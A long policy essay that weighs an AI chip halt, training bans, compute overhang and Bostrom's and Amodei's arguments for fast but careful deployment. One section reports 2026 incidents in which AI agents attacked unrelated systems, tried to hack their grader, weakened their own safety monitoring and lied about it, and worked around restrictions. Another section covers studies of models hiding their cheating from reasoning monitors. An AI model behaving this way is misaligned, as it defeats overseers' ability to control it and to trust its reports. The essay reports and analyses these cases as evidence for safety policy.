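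These findings are compatible. Inventing a method has often taken little compute, but the past pace of improvement relied on ever more compute to test methods and benefit from them. The third row of the table, which assumes research continues at full speed, therefore probably understates how much a long halt would slow AI, at least while humans do most of the research. However, this evidence doesn't establish that the slower rate would be 1.5-fold, and a single invention on the scale of the transformer could cancel several years of the delay.

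### Why an early halt buys more time

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. One of the model's milestones is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the model's developers tested what happens if compute for training and experiments stops growing. The test used the parameter estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

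| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Stopping in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years. Stopping in 2029 delays it by about one.

The difference arises because the freeze affects only the supply of new chips, not the existing stock. Researchers start with as much compute as they had the day before, and fall behind gradually as the chips they would have received fail to arrive. If the automated coder is a little over a year away, they miss out on little compute before they reach it. They also start from a larger stock, after two more years of growth.

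In the worked example, if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a halt stretches each remaining year to 2.3 years, so the delay is proportional to the time left. A halt today adds 3.5 years. If governments wait two years, effective compute will have grown 144-fold, leaving only a sevenfold gain, and a halt will add one year. If algorithmic progress slows to 1.5-fold a year, a halt adds 14 years today or four years after the wait.

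In the AI Futures runs, much of the delay comes from slower research. The developer's rough explanation is that ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while 100 times as many coders raises it only two- or threefold. Compute for experiments has also been growing faster than the workforce. On these assumptions, growth in compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If compute stops growing, software progress gradually slows towards 30% of its normal pace, averaging about half the normal pace over the first 12 years. Training compute also stops growing, so AI as a whole advances at about a quarter of its normal speed.

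Such exact dates deserve caution. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the forecasting model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The project has since reduced its reliance on time horizons and now gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. It also explicitly simulates the leading AI model's training run, which makes the forecasting model better suited to testing policies that cut compute.

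The default date has also moved. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its next update made the project's forecasts slightly earlier again. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If they are right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come about a year and a half before the automated coder. That is much closer to the 2029 run than to the 2027 run, so the nine-year delay is probably out of date, and one or two years is a better guess.

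A late freeze could still add a useful amount of time after the automated coder arrives, though people might not be able to put it to good use. In the 2029 run, getting from the automated coder to superintelligence takes about three times as long as it would without the freeze, so superintelligence arrives in 2035 instead of 2031. Most of the delay then comes when the AI systems are most capable.

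### Compute growth may slow anyway

A halt can only prevent growth that would otherwise have happened. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argued that growth would soon slow anyway, because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new advanced chip factory takes four or five. Investors also prefer to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. By Epoch AI's estimate, each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to this cycle. A trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 by simple extrapolation would then arrive around 2035.

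In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir_Nesov reaches a similar conclusion by looking at funding. Unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, funding cannot sustain the present growth in pretraining compute beyond about 2029, and repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050.

If compute only doubled each year without a halt, the worked example would reach 1,000-fold in 3.9 years, and the halt would delay that by 2.4 years instead of 3.5. A natural slowdown therefore makes a halt less valuable. It also makes an early halt look better than a late one, because an early halt removes the years of fastest growth. The AI Futures runs include some of this effect, since they assume that growth in compute for experiments falls from threefold to twofold a year by 2030.

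So far the evidence for a slowdown is mixed. Growth in chip sales has fallen a long way since 2023, but the largest technology companies are still raising their spending. Epoch AI also noted that developers can sometimes shorten the wait. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. AI could also earn enough to pay for the expansion, the exception Vladimir_Nesov allows for.

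### When AI does the research

All the estimates based on past progress describe a period when people did almost all the research. That is changing quickly. In November 2026 METR reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. One rough measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which Anthropic employees put uplift at 1.25-fold and then, seven months later, at fourfold. Employees probably overestimate it, and Kokotajlo estimates that it is twofold. He also estimates that the extra speed (uplift minus one) is now doubling every five months. If that continues, uplift would reach about 20-fold, the level expected of an automated coder, roughly 21 months after his estimate.

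From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year), and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. Help from AI could let the time horizon grow without matching growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues warn that their equation would no longer be accurate in a software-only takeoff, in which AI improves itself rapidly on existing hardware. But the survey figures come from a period when compute was growing fast, so they do not prove that AI would speed up research as much without new chips.

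The number of AI researchers can also grow while the number of chips stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology lets existing chips do more research, both by raising the research input from each unit of compute and by shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. For example, if the compute needed to run an AI worker falls to a third of its previous level each year, chips that support 100,000 workers today will support 900,000 in two years. But the model covers only the thinking part of research and leaves out the compute that experiments and training need.

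The main uncertainty is how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution. A laboratory short of chips can compensate by adding researchers if the elasticity is high, but they will add little if it is close to zero. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity in two ways. Compute and researchers were strong substitutes in the basic model, but the elasticity was about zero in a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Neither estimate is firm because the data were limited, particularly on research compute and wages.

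The AI Futures Model gives an intermediate estimate: better and more plentiful AI coders can raise research effort at most 15-fold if compute for experiments stays the same. If ten times the compute raises effort 2.5-fold, and this relationship holds over a wide range, a 15-fold increase would match the effect of about 900 times the compute. Compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take more than seven years to increase that much. Automated coders could therefore offset a large part of the effect of a halt.

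AI could also reduce the need for experiments by choosing them better. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this sort of judgement on tasks with checkable answers. Halving the number of experiments needed to find an improvement would in effect double the compute available for research.

For a halt that begins soon, this makes the 17-year figure in the worked example look optimistic. The figure assumes that research stays slow for more than a decade, but AI is already taking over parts of it. The estimate could still hold if large experiments are the bottleneck, or if governments also restrict the use of AI for AI research. Otherwise, a halt that covers only chips seems more likely to delay AI by a few years than by a few decades, and perhaps by less if the automated coder is very close.

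### Small clusters become more dangerous

During a halt, better algorithms also reduce the hardware that a dangerous training run needs. *The Closing Window* gives 10,000 to 100,000 chips as a rough size for training a frontier model today. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100,000. If algorithms improve threefold a year, after eight years the same training would fit on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored. It would take less than four years if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and about 22 years if they improve 1.5-fold.

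Progress on small clusters may be slower than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. But owners of small clusters can wait longer for a run to finish, and they can train on the output of stronger models. *The Closing Window* warns that techniques for training across distant clusters could also let people combine sites that are each small enough to be legal. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, although a lower size limit would bring more people under inspection.

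Chips that governments never find become more dangerous in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which is less optimistic than Krueger's 99.9%. In early 2026, the missing 1.5% would have been about 225,000 H100-equivalents. If algorithms improve threefold a year, those chips could do as much useful training after four years as the entire stock could at the start. Scattered chips would be hard to use together, but the inspectors' job would still get harder every year, even if nobody made another chip.

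Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. A model that needed 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, and if it can do AI research, its users could reduce the hardware needed to train the next dangerous model. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train one, and *The Closing Window* says controls on compute would probably be infeasible at that point. It concludes that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research as well as hardware.

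## The case for fast but careful deployment

An early halt on AI chips mostly adds years before AGI exists. Supporters of fast but careful deployment would rather reach dangerous or nearly dangerous systems soon and have the extra years once those systems exist.

### The sequence

No single document sets out the whole policy. It can be pieced together from Bostrom's 2026 paper and several essays by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic:

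1. Companies build quickly until AI is capable enough to help both customers and safety researchers.
2. They release it in stages, and independent testers examine each model before it reaches the public.
3. Systems fail in ways that society can survive, and companies report the failures and fix the causes.
4. Companies move people and compute into safety research, and use AI to speed that research up.
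5. Just before the most dangerous step, they slow down or pause until the evidence looks good enough.

Bostrom sees the full deployment of AGI as the dangerous step, while Amodei worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Both versions of the case depend on the last stage actually happening.

### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

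Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution nearly everyone now alive will die within a century. His argument takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people already alive, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing.

The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and someone who kept that death rate for life could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If launching superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

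(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Deploying AI would raise the average person's expected remaining lifespan as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%. Even at a 90% risk, it would rise from 40 years to 140.

The break-even risk depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. If those lives were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67%.

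In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom states openly that this paper leaves future people out, but Häggström thinks the restriction lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown the recommendation. He also fears what policymakers will do with that case.

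This omission is decisive for extinction risk because extinction would prevent every future generation from existing. The 170,000 deaths a day are terrible, but they do not bring extinction closer. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper on delayed technology, which took an impersonal standpoint that counts future people, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. The 97% figure measures how much extinction risk a person might accept in exchange for a much longer life, and it gives no reason to think that moving quickly makes extinction less likely.

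Häggström also doubts that the calculation describes what living people want. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about their descendants, or about humanity continuing. Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those already alive, and he thinks its effects roughly cancel out because the young and the old care about each other.

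Häggström also raises the question of consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, though he does not require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. One could reply that people who would die during a delay have not consented to the delay either, and Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch. That is a fair point about who is harmed by waiting, but it seems to support asking those people more than it supports letting a few companies decide.

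### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets the launch date vary. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed share each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

launch risk = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

Here m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress. If safety work removes a share g of the risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). The wait is ln(starting risk ÷ launch risk) ÷ r. The table applies these formulas to three starting risks.

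| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research progresses fast, the wait is short because researchers finish the useful work quickly. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If the risk is 50% and falls by 2% of its value each year, a year's wait lowers it by one percentage point. During that year about 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so on this accounting the wait loses more lives than it saves. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough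 to justify the delay.

Discounting, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future, usually lengthens the best wait, because centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon keeps most of its weight. With a 10% rate of safety progress and a 50% starting risk, a 3% discount rate moves the best wait from 9 years to 11. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, impatience to reach it cuts the wait to 7 years. Even if that life were infinitely better, the best wait would be between three and four years, because people would still want to improve their chances of living to see it. Bostrom also allows for people valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. This makes them more cautious, though typical values from health economics do not change the overall results much.

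All these waits are short because m<sub>0</sub> is large. For someone who cares only about extinction, the downside of a year's delay is the chance that something else wipes out humanity in that year. That chance is presumably far below 2.5%, so the best wait could be much longer.

### Why the pause comes late

In the model above, safety improves at a constant rate, but in Bostrom's multiphase model, progress is fastest just after AGI becomes possible and then slows.

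For example, suppose the risk is 50% when AGI becomes possible. Researchers then reduce it at a rate of 90% a year for three months, which brings it to 28%, and at 50% a year for another year, which brings it to 14%. After that, progress slows to 10% a year. The risk is already below the 19% launch threshold for that rate, so the formula implies a short pause of 15 months before launch.

When Bostrom lets decision-makers choose the length of the phases before and after AGI arrives, the best choice is often to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default. A month of delay just after AGI arrives reduces the risk far more than a month before it, so people who want to keep the total delay short should wait just after AGI arrives. This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

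The two halves of that slogan rest on different assumptions. The second half assumes only that researchers learn fastest once they have the real system, so someone who cares solely about extinction could accept it. The first half also requires time to be scarce, and in Bostrom's model it is scarce because people are dying. If those deaths are left out, a longer approach to AGI would add moderate progress before the fast progress begins. Researchers could also keep working after the 15 months in the example, since reducing the risk by 10% a year for another ten years would bring it from 14% to about 5%. Time could be scarce for other reasons, such as rivals catching up or a jump in capability when a long pause ends, but then the case for speed depends on those reasons.

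Bostrom also considers how the best length of a pause would change if the background danger changed. It would be shorter if near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, and longer if an anti-ageing treatment became available. If age-related decline slowed by 90% five years from now, a 50-year wait would expose people to about as much risk of death as nine and a half years at today's death rates (5 + 45 × 0.1). Such a treatment could be developed without superintelligence, so medical research is another way to reduce the conflict between living people's interests and a long delay.

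A further version adds safety tests. Decision-makers start out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They run another test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and each test fails with a probability equal to the system's true current risk. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. Tests this crude can expose a very dangerous system, but a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, and one with a 10% chance would pass nine times out of ten. That may be tolerable in Bostrom's framework, where either risk can be worth taking, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants the risk below 1%.

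### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom calls for a short, well-timed pause, but he thinks real pauses could easily go wrong. He lists these possibilities:

- Governments pause too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Badly designed rules create paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real danger.
- Development continues underground, or moves to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries.
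- A national-security exemption pushes AI into military projects, with less oversight and a greater danger of coups.
- Nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening to warnings.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies international competition.
- Countries agree to pause and then cheat, or fight over accusations of cheating.
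- The pause causes a recession, and people start to see the world as a struggle over limited resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to weaker AI and to other dangers that stronger AI could have reduced.
- Governments build a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause, and society becomes more totalitarian.
- Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends and society has had no practice with weaker systems. In the extreme case, dangerous AI ends up running on consumer hardware.
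- Some campaigners turn to extremism, and polarisation makes careful policy impossible.
- AI companies and officials close ranks, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.
- A temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban.

He gives no probabilities, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also accepts that even a failed campaign might bring more money into safety research. Several of the problems also apply to his own late pause, since rivals could cheat on it or exempt their armed forces. A hardware halt would avoid part of the overhang problem because chips would not pile up, but algorithms would still improve. The last item is a drawback mainly for people who eventually want superintelligence.

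### Amodei's change of course

Amodei's position changed considerably during 2026. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called for limited rules while people gathered evidence about whether they needed stronger ones. He wanted governments to intervene as precisely as possible, because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. He also considered a substantial slowdown unrealistic because authoritarian countries would keep developing AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as affirming a commitment to racing. He agreed that precise interventions are better, provided they are strong enough to work.

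By June, Amodei had some of the evidence he had been waiting for, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed real cybersecurity risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Independent testers would check them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments would be able to block or reverse a release. He thought the most powerful systems might later need to be treated more like nuclear materials, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

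Anthropic itself went further that month, suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown if the company's peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, the think tank IFP reports.

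Then, in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. One of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control.

Amodei's second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed individual agents for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions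 of dollars in damage.

The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei still thinks the pause demanded in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are different, and he believes one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument about the period after AGI arrives, except that Amodei thinks the most productive period for this work has already begun.

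How much one or two more years would help depends on the pace of safety research. Two years would remove three-quarters of the risk if research removes half of the remaining risk each year, but 19% if it removes a tenth. Amodei is probably right that researchers learn more from alignment work on today's models than they would have from the same work in 2023. His argument is weaker for preparations that don't need an advanced model. For example, governments could have spent the years since then recording where AI chips went and training inspectors, both of which would make a slowdown easier now.

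In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. The outline includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader policy of pacing the frontier. Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development, but he still calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. He wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and he thinks developers can build AI safely.

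He also rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers act. This is a useful correction to models that take the starting risk as given. But if carelessness raises the risk, the competition that speeds companies up could also make them dangerous.

### Are today's language models a safer route?

Another argument for moving quickly is that if people have to pass through a dangerous period, they should do it with today's kind of AI, whose reasoning they can partly read. Language models learn from human writing, and many reason in ordinary words before they answer. People or other AIs can check this reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. Researchers also have years of experience with such models. After a long halt, the first superintelligence might have a completely different design, perhaps one that does all its reasoning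 in numbers nobody can interpret.

Models' written reasoning is helpful but not reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model not to write down its intention to cheat on coding tasks. It often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Both experiments used models that are now old, but the results show that companies can lose the benefit of readable reasoning without changing to a new kind of AI.

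Amodei gives a related reason for hope in his January essay, where he argues that real models are psychologically complex and do not pursue one narrow goal with total focus, as some older arguments about AI risk seemed to assume. Mowshowitz replies that a system with many goals still benefits from power. He also expects the complexity to fade as AI becomes more capable, because he sees it mostly as a way of coping with limitations. Observations of today's models cannot settle whether the complexity will last in more capable ones.

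Fast deployment may not preserve readable reasoning. Writing out every step takes time and compute, so competing companies have a reason to replace it with something more efficient. If AI systems take over the research, they could find new designs within months, and an unfamiliar kind of AI would arrive sooner than under a halt. Requiring developers to keep reasoning readable would address the problem more directly, and governments could do that under either policy.

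A long wait might also produce better AI than today's models, or people better able to handle them. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent researchers to guide the transition. That would take decades and raise serious ethical problems, and nobody knows whether it would work. The claim about language models is a reasonable argument against waiting for an entirely new approach to AI, but a weak one against a pause of a year or two, during which the models would stay much the same.

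### What deployment taught in 2026

If developers learn safety from experience with real systems, they had many chances to learn in 2026. By the middle of October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

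Researchers had long predicted that AI agents might pursue a goal past the limits people set, but these incidents showed which instructions and settings triggered this behavior. They also changed what companies did. Amodei used the Hugging Face incident to argue for outside evaluators, who have since begun work at Anthropic. The company judged the impact of Claude's actions to be minimal, but it still cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

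However, people took months to learn of some incidents. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. If Amodei is right that a much more dangerous swarm could be 6 to 12 months away, a three-month delay would use up a quarter to a half of that time.

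Developers can also find a failure without understanding it. On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). By then, OpenAI had months of experience with misbehaving agents and could presumably read much of their written reasoning.

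The same day, METR published its review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

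This is probably the most important evidence against the policy as companies now practise it. Limited capability is the one protection that rapid progress is certain to remove. If safety methods had been keeping pace, METR should have been able to attribute more of the low risk to them. The review suggests that companies have so far become better at noticing problems than at solving them, though it covers one company at one time, and experience may help later.

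Much of this learning did not require public release either. Anthropic's cases came from evaluations and internal use. The same lessons might have come from fewer agents in a sealed copy of the internet, although agents may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Häggström raises the more serious worry that a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to hide both its goals and its abilities. A long record of small, visible failures might then be little help in predicting the first large one, and people could learn from that failure only if they survived it.

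### Would anyone stop?

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new government apparatus, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead. The 15-month pause in the worked example would be longer than most such leads, so companies would have to coordinate or governments would have to step in.

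Companies have strong reasons to keep going. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but asks why the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei published the September essay, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be sincere but argues that a company in that position should not decide how fast everyone goes. Häggström is harsher, and takes Amodei's writing as a sign that Amodei might start an irreversible transition without asking the rest of humanity.

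Some evidence points the other way. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate legally, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But embedded evaluators can only check whether a company keeps its promises and report what they find. Neither core commitment in Amodei's pacing essays specifies a test result that would force a company to stop, and he says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

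Bostrom also mentions the opposite danger, that people might never deploy the AI. Each time the launch date arrived, those in charge could find a reason to wait a little longer, especially if they were neither old nor ill. He thinks this is unlikely when several companies are competing, and the evidence from 2026 supports that view.

It may also be hard to tell where development ends and deployment begins. Bostrom's model has a single moment of launch, though he acknowledges that deployment may be gradual. Companies already use their best models internally to develop the next ones. If the dangerous step is self-improvement, a company could obey every rule about public release and still take that step inside its data centres. Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to close this gap, but in November 2026 they were still principles for a law that had not passed.

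## What happens when a pause ends

One of the failures Bostrom lists is a leap in AI at the end of a pause. Progress could build up during the pause and then arrive all at once, so nobody would have practice with the intermediate systems. For people who worry about extinction, this is also one of the main objections to pausing at all.

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose governments forbid anyone to train a model stronger than today's best and leave everything else alone. Factories keep making AI chips, and companies install them to serve customers. Researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments. The best model that someone could train therefore improves every month, even though the best existing model stays the same. When the ban ends, a developer moves its chips from serving customers to training, applies the methods found during the ban, and produces a model several generations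 ahead of anything people have seen.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman measures an overhang by how much leading developers could quickly increase their training compute if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. An overhang defined this way does no harm while limits on training compute hold, but it matters if governments suddenly lift them or a developer evades them.

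Stein-Perlman contrasts two simplified models of AI progress after a pause. In the catch-up model, progress follows an underlying trend, and developers soon return to it. In the other model, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves AI permanently three years behind where it would have been. He thinks the truth is somewhere in the middle but doesn't know where.

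One way to judge how easily developers could catch up after a pause is to imagine a model trained with GPT-4's compute in 2018, five years early. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the main thing missing, and catching up should be easy. If it would have been much worse, developers also needed the methods, data and experience of those five years. Stein-Perlman expects experience to help somewhat, because a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investors, recruits and user data, which speed up further progress. A pause weakens these effects, so he considers full catch-up unrealistic.

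Catching up is not always bad for safety. If a leading company pauses alone and then resumes progress at the old rate, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. If it can catch up, it keeps more of its lead. Bostrom's preferred pause, in which the leader uses part of its lead for safety work, would therefore shrink that lead less if catching up is easy.

### A three-year pause in numbers

In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches the dangerous level, 1,000 times today's, in 2.8 years. The example now also includes a three-year ban on stronger models.

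AI chip sales double every nine months. If nobody controls chips, quarterly sales grow 16-fold during the three-year ban, and the total stock grows by nearly as much. Algorithms improve threefold a year in the example, so they end up 27 times as efficient. A developer with the same share of the world's chips as before could then use 432 times as much effective compute (16 × 27), which is 2.4 years of progress at the old rate.

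| During the three-year ban | Backlog at the end | Equivalent normal progress | Time to reach 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research both continue | 432-fold | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips halted, research continues | 27-fold | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Chips continue, research stops | 16-fold | 1.1 years | 4.7 years |
| Chips halted, research slows to 1.5-fold a year | 3.4-fold | 6 months | 5.3 years |
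| Both stop | None | None | 5.8 years |

The last column assumes that developers use the whole backlog on the day the ban ends and that growth then returns to 12-fold a year. Both assumptions favor the overhang argument. Even so, the first row is a poor result for a pause, because a three-year ban delays dangerous AI by only about seven months and most of the progress arrives in one jump. Halting chips as well raises the delay to 20 months and makes the jump 16 times smaller.

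A hardware halt therefore changes the overhang but does not eliminate it. The halt keeps chips from accumulating during the pause, but methods still accumulate. Methods are harder to control than chips, and they help anyone with hidden chips even before the pause ends.

### When only the chips stop

The 27-fold backlog exists only if governments also restrict training. Under a halt on chips alone, developers would use each new method as they found it. Their models would still gain 27-fold over three years, but gradually, and researchers could study every step. A cap on the size of training runs has the opposite effect. Developers could use better methods in runs of the permitted size, while the chips piled up. (The AI Futures Project's Plan A would also let compute build up.)

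A chip halt would also end more slowly than a training ban. The most recent year's sales make up about 60% of the stock, so if every factory immediately returned to its old output, the stock would grow by about 60% in the first year. If governments had dismantled the factories, as Krueger proposes, recovery could take a decade. Under a training ban with no limit on chips, a 16-fold increase in the stock would already be installed and running when the ban ended.

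Two smaller backlogs could remain. First, engineers might keep designing better chips while production was halted. At the recent improvement rate of 1.49-fold a year, the first chips made after a three-year pause would give about 3.3 times as much computing power per dollar. MIRI's draft agreement restricts chip research too for this reason. Second, if new methods work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past methods did, some of their benefit would appear only when more chips arrived.

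### Altman's argument for speed

The overhang argument became prominent as a reason to build AGI soon. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination of timing and takeoff speed was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. He expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and to arrive with "less of a compute overhang". The slower takeoff would then give people time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment.

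The idea is that if the first AGI needs most of the computing power anyone can assemble, nobody can suddenly run a million copies of it. Chips get cheaper and more numerous over time, so the same AGI invented ten years later would have plenty of spare hardware to run on. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, an essay prompted by one of Altman's posts, adds that the longer companies wait to start spending enormous sums, the bigger the possible jump when they do. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concludes that a moratorium on large training runs directly increases this surplus, or overhang.

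The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* expressed doubt that OpenAI was following its own reasoning. The post argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

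### Christiano's half-year

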